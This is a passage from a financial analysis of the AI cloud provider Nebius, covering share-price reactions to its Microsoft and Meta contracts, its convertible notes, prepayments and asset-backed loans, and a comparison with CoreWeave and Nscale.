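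For the dedicated orders alone to be worth $4.3 billion, Meta would have to pay about $38 million per megawatt a year. Even the smaller gain left after the CoreWeave comparison would require $26 million. A hyperscaler signing for five years in March 2026 is very unlikely to have agreed to either price. The calculation leaves out tax and assumes that the site is worthless after five years, and investors in March could only guess at the costs. But reasonable changes to these assumptions would not raise the profit from the firm orders to $4.3 billion.

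Investors must therefore have been paying for something besides the contract's profit, possibly cheaper financing. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that the deal nearly doubled Nebius's customer commitments and would make it easier for the company to raise capital. The firm part of the deal increased commitments by about 60%, from $20.4 billion to $32.4 billion. Including the backstop, they would more than double. Nebius tested Mueller's argument the next morning by seeking $3.75 billion from investors.

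The contract could also lead to others. Meta placed this much larger order after Nebius had already delivered an earlier one, which is a better recommendation to other hyperscalers than Nebius's own marketing. If investors thought the deal made a second contract of the same size more likely, the price they paid for the shares would have included part of that contract's expected value.

A fall in perceived risk might have been enough to raise Nebius's share price without any new revenue. Suppose investors value the company by estimating its worth in five years and discounting that to the present. If the Meta contract led them to accept a return of 12% a year instead of 15%, today's value would rise by 14%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how a contract that changes few forecasts can still move the share price.

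Some buyers may have paid little attention to these calculations. Messages about Nebius on Stocktwits, a social network for private investors, rose by nearly 3,000% in 24 hours, according to Asianet Newsable. One user predicted "generational wealth". Such buyers can push up a share price for a day and then sell just as quickly.

### Reactions to the earlier contracts

The Microsoft contract had a far larger effect. Nebius disclosed it on Monday 8 September 2025, and the next day its shares rose 49%, from $64.06 to $95.72. The 53% gain in the title of Bloomberg Law's *Nebius Soars 53% as Microsoft Deal Validates Russian Breakup* (2025) was from earlier in the session. Investors traded about 88 million shares that day, seven times the usual number.

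| Contract | Firm value | Share price change | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2025 | $17.4 billion | +49% | +$7.4–8.0 billion |
| Meta, November 2025 | $3 billion | −7% | Mixed with other news |
| Meta, March 2026 | $12 billion | +15% | +$4.3 billion |

The range for Microsoft reflects uncertainty about the number of Nebius shares, which was between 232 million and 254 million. Much of the difference in percentages arises because Nebius's market value nearly doubled between the two announcements. The reactions are more alike when measured against the committed value of each contract. Investors added 42 to 46 cents to Nebius's market value for each dollar that Microsoft promised, and 36 cents for each dollar of Meta's firm orders.

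Microsoft's contract should have added somewhat more to Nebius's market value per dollar of contract than Meta's did, because it was the first. Before September 2025, investors had little reason to think that a hyperscaler would trust a former Russian internet company with such an order. By March 2026 they had seen two such contracts, so they learned less from a third about what Nebius could become. But the March deal also included the backstop on top of Meta's firm orders, and it still added less market value per dollar.

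The market's reaction to the first Meta contract is a poor guide to how investors value contracts, because Nebius announced the contract together with its third-quarter results on 11 November 2025. The shares closed down 7%. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius inks $3B data center deal with Meta after missing revenue expectations* (2025) attributed the drop to the results, in which revenue of $146.1 million fell short of analysts' forecasts. Nebius also announced that day that it might sell up to 25 million new shares on the market, about a tenth of the existing number, which would have worried shareholders whatever the results had been.

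At 40 cents per dollar, a $3 billion contract would have added $1.2 billion, or a few per cent, to Nebius's value at the time. Disappointing revenue and a large share sale could easily outweigh that. Asianet Newsable reported that the shares rose at first that day, so some investors probably welcomed the contract before others had read the rest of the announcement.

### What analysts said

Most analysts recommended the shares in March, but their price targets, or estimates of where the shares would trade in about a year, varied widely. The firm-by-firm figures come from Investing.com's *Nebius Group NV (NBIS)*.

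| Firm | Date | Rating | Target | Compared with $129.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.A. Davidson | 16 March | Buy | $200, up from $150 | +54% |
| BWS Financial | 16 March | Buy | $200, up from $130 | +54% |
| Citi | 16 March | Buy, high risk | $169, first target | +30% |
| Bank of America | 24 March | Buy | $150, first target | +16% |
| Morgan Stanley | 16 March | Hold | $126, unchanged | −3% |

Alexander Platt of D.A. Davidson argued that the Meta contract put Nebius in the same class as CoreWeave. He expected it to sign another large hyperscaler within a year, as Khan (2026) reported for the financial site Barchart. He raised his price target by $50, and the shares rose by $17 that day.

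Tyler Radke of Citi expected the power used by AI data centres to grow from 18 gigawatts in 2025 to 110 gigawatts in 2030, and thought Nebius would win a growing share of that market. He liked its mix of long contracts, short contracts and pay-as-you-go sales, which he thought would let it adapt as customers moved from training models to running them. Wolf wrote in the Barron's article *Nebius Falls on Bond Offering* that CoreWeave relied more on fixed contracts of four to six years.

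Radke also gave the clearest warning of any analyst who recommended buying the shares. He rated them "High Risk" because they had a short trading history, data centres need a lot of capital, news about AI moves the price sharply, and Nebius depends on a few large customers. Citi expected Meta and Microsoft to supply around 40% of Nebius's recurring revenue in 2026. The share price was volatile on 17 March, the day after he published.

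In January, Morgan Stanley had rated the shares "equal weight", its equivalent of a hold. It kept that rating and its $126 price target after the Meta announcement, and Monday's rise took the shares above the target. Weiss Ratings had cut Nebius from "hold" to "sell" in January.

The main argument against buying the shares was their price. Khan put them at about 54 times sales, which matches a calculation from Nebius's 2025 revenue and its market value before the jump. By Monday's close, the multiple was about 62. But Nebius was growing so fast that a multiple of past sales overstates how expensive the shares were. It had forecast 2026 revenue of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion, and its market value was about ten times that.

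Some supporters, by contrast, overstated Nebius's expected revenue. Barchart reported the argument that the company could have $7 billion to $9 billion in revenue by 2026. That range was Nebius's target for annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) at the end of the year, and it was more than double the sales the company expected to book during 2026. Confusing the two figures would make the shares look less than half as expensive relative to 2026 sales as they were.

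At the end of March, analysts' price targets for Nebius ranged from $85 to $291. The analysts had the same contracts and forecasts to work from, so they must have disagreed mostly about what Nebius would earn after 2026. In April, Goldman Sachs raised its estimates by 30% to 54%, according to Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs resets Nebius stock price target for rest of 2026* (2026). A precise price target is hard to justify when the estimates behind it can change that much in one revision.

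### Why the note sale took back most of the gain

Nebius announced before trading began on 17 March that it would sell $3.75 billion of convertible notes. Saifutdinova's *Nebius to raise $3.75 billion through convertible bonds* reported that the shares were down more than 5% before the market opened and 8.5% shortly afterwards. At their lowest they traded at $113.11, 16 cents above their price before the Meta announcement. They closed at $116.33, the price Nebius (2026) used when it set the terms of the notes. AllMind's *Stock Market Today, March 17* gave the close as $116.25 and reported that the Nasdaq rose 0.47% that day, so a general market decline does not explain the fall.

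The shares lost $13.52 of the $16.90 they had gained on Monday. That cut Nebius's market value by about $3.4 billion, almost as much as the company wanted to borrow, although Nebius would have the borrowed cash and then the data centres it paid for.

Most reports blamed the drop on dilution, the reduction in existing owners' share of a company when it issues new shares. On the final terms, the notes could convert into about 22 million shares, which would reduce existing owners' stake in Nebius by 8%. But holders have a reason to convert only if the share price climbs well above $180, and Nebius gets $4.0 billion in the meantime. The expected loss from dilution is therefore much less than 8%, while the shares fell 10.4%, 6 percentage points more than CoreWeave's. Investors didn't know the terms during Tuesday's trading and may have feared worse ones, but that can hardly explain all of the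 difference.

A convertible note sale can also push a share price down when its buyers hedge against losses. Many of these buyers are hedge funds with no opinion about the company. They buy the note, borrow some of the company's shares and sell them, which is called short selling. If the share price falls, the note loses value, but the fund can make up the loss by buying back the shares for less than it sold them for. It earns its return from the note's interest and from adjusting the hedge as the price moves.

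This hedging puts a large number of shares on sale at once. If hedge funds bought all the notes and sold one share for every two that the notes could turn into, they would sell 11 million shares. Average trading in Nebius is about 14 million shares a day. The one-for-two ratio is an assumption, and some buyers probably didn't hedge. But other traders know this selling is coming and often sell ahead of it. Nearly 57 million shares changed hands on 17 March, about four times the usual number.

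The timing of the note sale may also have worried investors. Managers know more about their company than outsiders do and prefer to sell securities when the price is high, so a sale the morning after a 15% jump can suggest that they think the shares are expensive. This was weak evidence here, because investors knew Nebius needed billions to build Meta's clusters. The notes also added debt, which Nebius must repay before shareholders get anything if the business fails. People who had bought the shares for a quick profit also had a reason to sell.

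If temporary selling caused part of the fall, the shares should have partly recovered after the note sale. On Wednesday, Nebius increased the offering to $4.0 billion, and the shares rose as much as 5% during the day. Stock Track's *NEBIUS Soars 5.00% Intraday Following Upsized $4 Billion Convertible Notes Offering* linked the rise to the successful pricing. The shares closed at $121.52 on Thursday, and their two days of gains had recovered 38% of Tuesday's loss, which is consistent with the hedging explanation but doesn't prove it.

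The recovery didn't last, and Nebius closed at $92.26 on 30 March, lower than before either the Nvidia or the Meta announcement. Rallies' *Nebius drops as $4.34B convertible-notes financing fuels dilution and hedging fears* attributed one of the later falls to the notes, but funds do most of their hedging when they buy the notes, so this is a weaker explanation for a later fall. Between 17 and 30 March, Nebius fell 21% and CoreWeave fell 16%, which suggests that most of Nebius's decline came from a general retreat from neocloud shares.

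## How Nebius pays for its data centres

Nebius spent $15.4 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, while its revenue was $2.0 billion. The convertible notes that upset shareholders in March covered about 28% of that spending. Most of the rest came from customers, share buyers, Nvidia and later lenders.

### The gap between spending and revenue

Nebius pays for chips months before they earn rent, and then needs two years or more to recover their cost. It is growing too fast to buy new machines with the rent from old ones, as a cloud company of steady size could. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent $7.3 billion, more than the $5.6 billion book value of all the property and equipment it owned at the start of the year.

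Nebius's existing business contributed almost nothing to the cost of its data centres in the first half of 2026. According to *Nebius Group N.V. (NASDAQ: NBIS)*, operations brought in $4.5 billion of cash in that period, but $4.4 billion of it was customers' payments for computing that Nebius had yet to deliver. Without these prepayments, operations brought in $0.1 billion, after an outflow of $1.2 billion in 2025.

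In November 2025, Volozh told shareholders that Nebius would use at least three sources of money, which Capital Brief listed as corporate debt, asset-backed financing and equity. The largest source in the first half of 2026 was customer prepayments, which were not on that list. Nebius raised nothing from asset-backed loans until July.

| Source, first half of 2026 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
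| Customer prepayments (net increase) | 4.4 | 32% |
| Convertible notes | 4.3 | 32% |
| Shares sold on the market | 2.8 | 21% |
| Nvidia's investment | 2.0 | 15% |
| Total | 13.6 | 100% |

Capital expenditure over those six months was $8.1 billion. Nebius kept much of the difference to pay larger bills later, and its cash rose from $3.7 billion to $8.0 billion.

### Convertible notes

Investors accept a lower interest rate on a convertible note than on an ordinary bond because they may gain more by exchanging the note for shares.

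Nebius first sold such notes for the AI business in June 2025, in one series paying 2% and due in 2029 and another paying 3% and due in 2031. In September, two days after signing the Microsoft contract, it priced another $2.75 billion (Nebius, 2025). Half pay 1% and are due in 2030, and the other half pay 2.75% and are due in 2032. Nebius had planned to sell only $2.0 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nebius Group’s Upsized 144A Offering of US$2.75 Billion* (2025). Nebius raised $4.2 billion from notes in 2025.

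The two sales in 2026 were larger. Nebius closed the March sale at $4.34 billion, after the bank handling it used part of its option to buy more (Nebius, 2026). The August sale grew from a planned $4.5 billion to $5.75 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nebius Group’s Upsized US$5.75 Billion Convertible Senior Notes Offering* (2026). The August terms come from StorageNewsletter's *Nebius Group Announces Pricing of Upsized Private Offering of $5.0 Billion* (2026).

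| Sold | Due | Amount ($ billion) | Interest | Conversion price | Repayment at maturity | Yearly cost if nobody converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | March 2031 | 2.59 | 1.25% | $183.22 | 120% | 4.9% |
| March 2026 | March 2033 | 1.75 | 2.625% | $180.31 | 120% | 5.1% |
| August 2026 | February 2030 | 3.45 | 0.50% | $313.46 | 110% | 3.3% |
| August 2026 | February 2034 | 2.30 | 4.50% | $324.65 | 125% | 7.2% |

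The notes cost Nebius more than their interest rates alone, because the amount it owes grows until maturity. If no noteholders convert, Nebius will repay $1.8 billion more than it borrowed on these four series, plus interest. The last column is an estimate that includes this growth but not the banks' fees.

The notes due in March 2031 show how the two sides share the outcome. Someone who lends Nebius $1,000 gets $12.50 in interest each year. At the end, the holder chooses between $1,200 in cash and the value of 5.4579 shares:

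*Final payment = the larger of $1,200 and 5.4579 × share price*

| Share price in March 2031 | Value of 5.4579 shares | Noteholder's final payment | Value of $1,000 put into shares at $116.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $600 | $1,200 | $946 |
| $200 | $1,092 | $1,200 | $1,719 |
| $250 | $1,364 | $1,364 | $2,149 |

At a share price of $110, the noteholder takes the cash and makes a modest profit, while the shareholder loses money. At $250, the noteholder gains 36% plus interest, but the shareholder more than doubles their money. The conversion price of $183.22 is $1,000 divided by 5.4579. Converting at maturity means giving up $1,200, so it is worthwhile only if the shares are above $219.86.

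At a share price of $110, Nebius would need $3.1 billion in cash to repay the whole series. At $250, it would owe $3.5 billion, which it can pay in cash, shares or a mixture. Paying entirely in shares would take 14.1 million shares. Paying the $1,200 per note in cash and only the excess in shares would take 1.7 million, so the dilution depends partly on how much cash Nebius has by then.

The noteholders' main risk is that Nebius can't pay. The notes are unsecured, so a lender whose loan is secured on particular chips would have a claim on those chips before the noteholders. Shareholders face the risk that Nebius will need a lot of cash after its share price has fallen, when raising money is hardest. About $5.2 billion of notes fall due in 2030 and another $3.1 billion in March 2031. The Microsoft contract and Meta's first contract end at around the same time.

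### Swapping old notes for shares

Alongside the August sale, Nebius exchanged $800 million of its June 2025 notes for about 15.8 million shares, or one share for roughly every $51 of debt. Its stock closed at $223.90 that day, so the shares were worth $3.5 billion, more than four times the debt they replaced.

The holders already had the right to nearly all of those shares. Nebius recorded a one-time cost of only $49.5 million for getting them to convert early, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). The exchange removed $800 million of debt without using cash, but it also diluted existing shareholders, which until then had been only a possibility.

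A convertible note with a low coupon can therefore cost existing shareholders a lot if the company does well. Selling shares in June 2025 would probably have cost them even more, because companies normally set the conversion price above the market price. An ordinary bond would have left them the whole gain, but Nebius had almost no cloud revenue then and would have paid much higher interest, if it had found lenders at all.

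Even with low rates on its notes, interest cost Nebius $112.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its operating profit of $50.4 million.

### Share sales and dilution

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, so this is the safest kind of funding when its income is uncertain. However, issuing new shares dilutes the existing owners' stakes.

In September 2025 Nebius sold $1.0 billion of shares and gave the banks an option to buy another $150 million (Nebius, 2025). The banks used it, since the year's share sales totalled $1.15 billion. In November Nebius announced an at-the-market programme, which lets banks sell shares gradually at the market price instead of all at once. Such sales usually move the share price less, and the company can stop them when the price is low.

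StorageNewsletter reported that Nebius raised $2.86 billion by selling treasury shares in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that money probably came through this programme. The number of shares outstanding rose by about 18 million between March and the end of June. If Nebius sold all of these shares for cash, it received about $160 for each. At the 30 March closing price of $92.26, it would have had to sell 31 million shares to raise the same amount.

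| Date or event | Shares (million) | Stake of an investor who owned 1% in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, after the sale of the Russian business | 199.0 | 1.00% |
| December 2024, after the private placement | 232.3 | 0.86% |
| March 2026 | about 254 | 0.78% |
| End of June 2026 | 271.9 | 0.73% |
| Late August 2026, after the note exchange | 289.9 | 0.69% |
| Adding Nvidia's warrant | 311.0 | 0.64% |
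| Adding the 2026 notes, if all convert into shares | 352.9 | 0.56% |

The December 2024 figure is July's count plus only the placement shares. The last row includes 18.1 million shares for the August notes. The Energy Mag's *Nebius Upsizes Convertible Note Sale to $5 Billion for AI Buildout* gave 15.7 million, before the banks bought another $750 million of notes. The September 2025 notes could add roughly 20 million more shares if Nebius set their conversion price at a premium similar to that of the later notes.

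An investor who never sold would therefore have lost almost a third of their percentage stake by August 2026, before counting the warrant or the remaining notes. But each of their shares would have risen from $21 at the placement to $213.93. Dilution hurts shareholders when a company sells new shares cheaply or earns too little on the money, but Nebius sold most of its new shares after large price rises.

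### Customer prepayments

AI companies that need scarce computing have increasingly paid Nebius in advance to secure it. About 70% of the deals signed in the second quarter of 2026 included prepayments, according to Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom*. These prepayments covered 50% to 60% of the capital spending for those deals. If the deals with and without prepayments were of similar size, customers financed about 39% of the capital spending for all the quarter's deals.

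For the third quarter, Nebius put the share at more than 100%, though ServerNews specified that this applied only to deals meeting certain criteria, not to every contract signed that quarter. At a building cost of $40 million per megawatt and a yearly price of $25 million per megawatt, a customer who covers the whole cost pays 19 months' rent before using any machines, which is 80% of the total price of a two-year contract.

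By November Nebius expected about $10 billion of prepayments in 2026 and $17 billion to $20 billion in 2027. Its August forecast for 2026 was more than $9 billion. The 2026 prepayments would cover only about 37% of that year's expected capex. Coverage is high on new deals, but much of the spending is for older contracts and for capacity Nebius has yet to sell.

A prepayment carries no interest, but Nebius must later supply the computing it covers without further payment. The example below compares two three-year contracts for one megawatt at the same price, one with a $40 million prepayment and one without. Running costs are $6 million a year.

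| $ million | No prepayment | $40 million prepayment |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | −40.0 | −40.0 |
| Customer's payment before the start | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Money Nebius has to raise | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Rent received in cash each year | 25.0 | 11.7 |
| Cash left each year after running costs | 19.0 | 5.7 |
| Cash left after three years, including the building cost | 17.0 | 17.0 |

Nebius reports $25 million of revenue a year in both cases and ends up with the same amount of cash. With the prepayment it avoids borrowing, but it has spent most of the rent before the contract starts, so the prepaid megawatt then produces little cash for repaying the company's other debts.

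A customer that pays in advance takes on some of the risk that a bank would otherwise carry. If Nebius failed after spending the money, the customer could get neither the computing nor its money back. If Nebius delivered late, it might owe compensation or a refund while the money was tied up in unfinished machines. By the end of September, customers had paid for about $9.4 billion of computing that Nebius had not yet delivered.

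This source of money also depends on continued growth. When new prepayments slow, Nebius will still have to provide the computing that customers have already paid for, and its cash from operations will fall well below its reported revenue. *Nebius Group N.V. (NASDAQ: NBIS)* argues that a funding squeeze among loss-making AI companies would stop their prepayments before it stopped their demand for computing. That seems right, because a company short of cash can keep renting month by month but can't easily pay 18 months in advance.

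### Borrowing against a contract

Nebius can also borrow against the rent it expects from a customer with good credit. It puts the chips and the contract into a subsidiary, which takes out the loan. The customer's payments cover running costs first, then interest and repayment, and Nebius keeps what is left. If the subsidiary doesn't pay, the lenders can take its assets. They care much more about whether the customer will pay than about Nebius's finances.

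On 17 July 2026 Nebius (2026) announced its first loan of this kind, for about $775 million, due on 31 October 2030. The Japanese bank MUFG arranged and underwrote it, and ABN AMRO, Bank of America, Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Citi, Crédit Agricole, ING, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also took part. The interest rate is 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on what American financial firms pay to borrow overnight against government bonds. CoreWeave was paying considerably more for its loans that summer.

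The borrowers are two subsidiaries, one American and one Finnish, which signed on 10 July, according to BTW Media. They pledged nearly all their assets, and Nebius pledged its shares in them. The Energy Mag reported that they must keep their cash flow at 1.15 times the interest and repayments due. Nebius Group gave only limited guarantees, covering misconduct by the borrowers and certain management and data-centre services. If the contract stopped producing enough money for other reasons, the lenders would mostly have to rely on the pledged assets.

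The announcement described the customer only as investment-grade, meaning that rating agencies think it very likely to repay its debts. The customer is most likely Meta, because Nebius had finished delivering Meta's first contract by February and was still delivering Microsoft's. Nebius also said that the loan and the customer's payments together covered more than 100% of the cost of installing the GPUs, but the loan alone probably covered less than the full cost.

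The Next Web questioned whether Nebius could repeat such loans on a large scale, because that depends on how much lenders think used chips will be worth. Resale value was a small risk in the first loan because a five-year contract that began in late 2025 or early 2026 would outlast the loan, so the rent could repay the banks even if the chips were worthless afterwards. Resale value would matter if the customer left because Nebius had broken the contract, or if Nebius wanted to borrow against shorter contracts with weaker customers.

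### Can these sources cover most of 2027?

Nebius expects prepayments and loans backed by investment-grade contracts to cover 75% to 85% of its 2027 capex, according to 金融界. With planned spending of $40 billion to $45 billion, that leaves $6.0 billion to $11.3 billion to be covered by notes, shares and the company's own cash.

Prepayments of $17 billion to $20 billion would cover less than half of the total in most cases. Nebius would need $10 billion to $13 billion of contract-backed loans to reach 75% of the lower capex figure, and $18 billion to $21 billion to reach 85% of the higher one. The July loan was for less than $0.8 billion, so Nebius would have to borrow at least 13 times as much in this way within about a year.

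The terms of that loan give a rough idea of how much debt Nebius's contracts could support. If running costs take half the rent, 50 cents of each dollar remain. Under the 1.15 rule, about 43 cents of that can go to lenders, which would repay a loan of about 37 cents over five years at an assumed interest rate of 6.5%. The Microsoft contract and Meta's firm orders from March are together worth $29.4 billion, which would support nearly $11 billion of loans. If lenders also counted Meta's $15 billion backstop in full, that would rise to about $16 billion.

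| 2027 funding | Left to raise if capex is $40 billion | Left to raise if capex is $45 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius covers 85% | $6.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Nebius covers 75% | $10.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Expected prepayments and $11 billion of loans | $9–12 billion | $14–17 billion |
| Expected prepayments and no new loans | $20–23 billion | $25–28 billion |

The lower end of Nebius's claim is therefore plausible, but the upper end would require either new contracts with equally strong customers or lenders willing to accept the backstop. The AI cloud deals won't help much, because a contract largely paid in advance has little rent left to pledge. Timing is also an obstacle, since the July loan came after the machines were running and Meta's next capacity starts to arrive only in early 2027. If banks again wait until the machines are running, Nebius will have to pay for them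 before it can borrow.

ServerNews reported the claim differently, with Nebius's own cash included in the 75% to 85%. That would make the target easier to reach but less impressive. Nebius had $7.4 billion at the end of September and still expected to spend about $11.6 billion by the end of the year. Even with the remaining prepayments for 2026, it seemed likely to need new money before 2027.

Nebius raised about $15 billion from notes, share sales and Nvidia in the first eight months of 2026. Raising another $6 billion to $11 billion in 2027 looks manageable if investors remain willing. If Nebius raised it all by selling new shares at $200 each, it would have to issue 30 million to 56 million, or 10% to 18% of the number of shares in late August, including Nvidia's. A lower share price would mean more dilution. Nebius also has to cover interest and any operating losses, which are not part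 of capex.

### Data centres that partners pay for

Nebius could avoid much of this fundraising through its asset-light model, in which a partner buys the machines and Nebius earns a fee. At $40 million per megawatt, using this model for a 100-megawatt site would save Nebius $4 billion in capital spending.

If a megawatt rents for $22.5 million a year and Nebius keeps, for illustration, a fifth of that, it would earn $4.5 million. That is much less than the $16.5 million left after running costs at its own site, but Nebius would have invested almost nothing. The partner would carry the risk that rents fall or the chips become obsolete, unless Nebius had guaranteed it a minimum income. A partner with scarce power and its own chips could probably demand most of the profit.

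In the third quarter of 2026, a new partner arrangement brought Nebius roughly $325 million of one-time revenue, a third of the quarter's sales. Excluding it, revenue was about $656 million, up 13% from the second quarter, compared with 68% when it is included. Estimated from the smaller revenue figure, Nebius's average capacity in use was about 0.22 gigawatts, compared with 0.33 gigawatts if estimated from total revenue.

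The one-time amount also almost exactly matches the $324 million that came from Nebius's largest customer that quarter, so that customer was probably the partner, not Microsoft.

The remaining $656 million is surprisingly low, because Nebius's ARR of $3.0 billion in June implies revenue of $250 million a month, or $750 million a quarter. Either some of June's revenue didn't recur, or the arrangement replaced rent that Nebius would otherwise have earned. In both cases, the third quarter's total is a poor basis for estimating how much rent will be available to repay Nebius's debts.

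## How CoreWeave and Nscale compare

CoreWeave and Nscale compete with Nebius to rent Nvidia chips to hyperscalers and AI companies. CoreWeave, based in New Jersey, is the largest of the three, with 3.7 times Nebius's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and more than three times its debt. Nscale, based in London, has customer contracts worth over twice as much as Nebius's, but has not yet built most of the data centres it needs to fulfil them.

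### From cryptocurrency mining to AI

Three former commodity traders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, founded CoreWeave in 2017 under the name Atlantic Crypto. They bought GPUs to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid people to run huge numbers of calculations on their computers. Mining income depended on the currency's price, so the company also began renting its GPUs to other users. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI companies were soon seeking as many GPUs as they could get.

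CoreWeave listed on Nasdaq in March 2025, raising $1.5 billion at $40 a share, below the $47 to $55 it had hoped for. Microsoft had supplied 62% of its 2024 revenue, which worried many investors. During 2025, OpenAI signed three contracts with CoreWeave worth up to $22.4 billion in total, and Meta signed one worth up to $14.2 billion that runs to 2031.

Nvidia supports CoreWeave in more ways than it supports Nebius. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026 at $87.20 each, and at the 16 November price of $49.88 they were worth $1.1 billion. It has also promised, until April 2032, to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Meta's $15 billion backstop for Nebius works in a similar way but is better evidence of demand, because Meta can use the computing in its own products, while Nvidia earns money from the chips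 whether or not anyone needs them.

Nscale also began in cryptocurrency. Founded by Josh Payne, it split off from the mining company Arkon Energy in early 2024, according to Dina (2026) in *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog*. Miners' skill at finding places with plenty of cheap electricity carries over to AI data centres, but it helps much less with the software and networking needed to run thousands of chips as one machine. Nebius inherited engineers who had done similar work for a search engine.

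Nscale's value rose nearly fivefold in six months. In September 2025 the Norwegian industrial group Aker led a $1.1 billion funding round that included Nvidia and Nokia. Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that Aker put in $285 million of cash and land for 9.3% of the company, which implies a value of about $3.1 billion. Nscale then raised another $433 million through an agreement to issue shares later, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Nscale Announces $433 Million Pre-Series C SAFE*. By March 2026 investors valued the company at $14.6 billion and put in $2 billion at that price. Nscale's 2025 revenue was about $33 million.

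### The three companies side by side

The table uses the closest available dates for each measure. "Estimate" marks figures calculated from revenue or chip numbers.

| | Nebius | CoreWeave | Nscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Yandex's Dutch parent | Ethereum miner, 2017 | Split from a crypto miner, 2024 |
| Ownership | Nasdaq; Volozh controls the votes | Nasdaq; founders hold ten-vote shares | Private; investors include Aker, Third Point and Nvidia |
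| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $0.59 billion | Up to $2.66 billion | Over $0.1 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $0.98 billion | $3.66 billion | – |
| Contracted revenue, summer 2026 | Over $40 billion (August) | $104 billion (June) | About $103 billion (August) |
| Contracted power | 4 GW (November 2026) | 2.9 GW (September 2025) | Over 10 GW (August 2026) |
| Power in use (estimate) | 0.2–0.3 GW | 1.2–1.6 GW | 0.05 GW |
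| Largest customer | 33% of third-quarter revenue | 30% of third-quarter revenue | Anthropic, 43% of contracted revenue |
| Capex in 2026 | About $27 billion | $37–39 billion | – |
| Debt, September 2026 | About $14 billion | $46.9 billion | – |
| Cost of borrowing | 0.5–4.5% interest on 2026 convertible notes | 7–7.5% on a planned secured loan, about 15% on its bonds | – |
| Servers written off over | Five years, formerly four | Six years | – |
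| Software | Own AI cloud, Token Factory, Tavily | Own AI cloud, Weights & Biases | Basic clusters, pay-per-token service, Anyscale |
| Market value, March 2026 | $33 billion | Up to $48 billion | $14.6 billion |

CoreWeave's recent figures come from Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. The article reports a third-quarter loss of $709 million, or $1.27 a share, which implies 558 million shares. The March market value is that share count multiplied by the closing price on 16 March. It is an upper limit, because CoreWeave probably had fewer shares then.

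The three companies count contracted revenue differently. CoreWeave's "backlog" includes remaining performance obligations, which are the accounting figure, plus other revenue it expects under signed contracts. Nebius's total appears to leave out the $15 billion that Meta may never have to pay. Nscale's total includes a contract that Anthropic may be able to end if the work falls behind.

The totals are also a poor guide to when the money will arrive. At their second-quarter pace, CoreWeave would need about 10 years to earn its contracted revenue, Nebius would need 17, and Nscale would need roughly 250. CoreWeave has already built a large part of the capacity it sold, while Nscale still has to build almost all of its capacity.

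Nscale's power figure is even harder to interpret. In early August, according to Dina, the company had 831 megawatts and was aiming for 10 gigawatts. Its September share filing put the power it "owned or controlled" in August at more than 10 gigawatts, according to 金融界's *AI"新云"运营商Nscale(NSCL.US)冲刺美股IPO 拟募资最高30亿美元 Anthropic豪掷450亿美元锁定算力* (2026). Nscale could not have added 9 gigawatts in a few weeks, so most of the larger figure is probably the full potential of a campus in West Virginia. The first 2 gigawatts there are due in the first half of 2028 and the rest by 2031, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*.

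The estimates of power in use are rough. CoreWeave had 0.59 gigawatts running in September 2025. To earn its revenue a year later, it would have needed 1.6 gigawatts at the same revenue per megawatt, or 1.2 gigawatts at Nebius's average of $12 million per megawatt. Nscale had 25,000 chips running in the summer, enough to use about 50 megawatts.

### What heavy borrowing does

CoreWeave first borrowed against its GPUs and a customer's contract in 2023, through a subsidiary, three years before Nebius did the same. Borrowing this way let a young company with little money of its own buy tens of billions of dollars of equipment without its founders having to give up most of their shares.

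In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's operations earned $207 million, but it owed $846 million in interest, or 23% of its revenue. Nebius's interest was 11% of its revenue.

Nebius has slightly more debt than CoreWeave relative to its revenue. CoreWeave's debt is about 3.2 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Nebius's is 3.6 times, or more than five times excluding the quarter's one-time partner revenue. Their borrowing costs differ more. Nebius borrowed mostly through convertible notes, so its shareholders bear part of the cost through dilution. It also had $7.4 billion in cash, about half of what it owed.

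The amount of debt and its interest rate strongly affect the owners' returns. For example, suppose a 100-megawatt site costs $4 billion, brings in $2 billion a year when full, costs $600 million a year to run and wears out over five years. The table shows the owners' yearly pre-tax return on their own money.

| Capacity rented | Profit before interest | Owners borrow 25% at 7% | Owners borrow 85% at 7% | Owners borrow 85% at 15% |
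|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $600 million | 18% | 60% | 15% |
| 75% | $100 million | 1% | −23% | −68% |
| 50% | −$400 million | −16% | −106% | −152% |

If the owners borrow most of the cost at 7% interest, their return on a full site more than triples, but they lose their entire investment within a year if half the machines stand idle. At 15% interest, they take the same risk without raising their return, because a full site earns only 15% without debt.

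CoreWeave's six-year depreciation period also makes its profits look higher. The company expects to spend about $38 billion on capex in 2026. If 80% of that goes to computing hardware, as at Nebius, depreciating it over five years instead of six would add about $250 million in costs a quarter once all the machines were running, more than CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter. A fair comparison of the two companies' profits would use the same depreciation period for both.

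### The October sell-off

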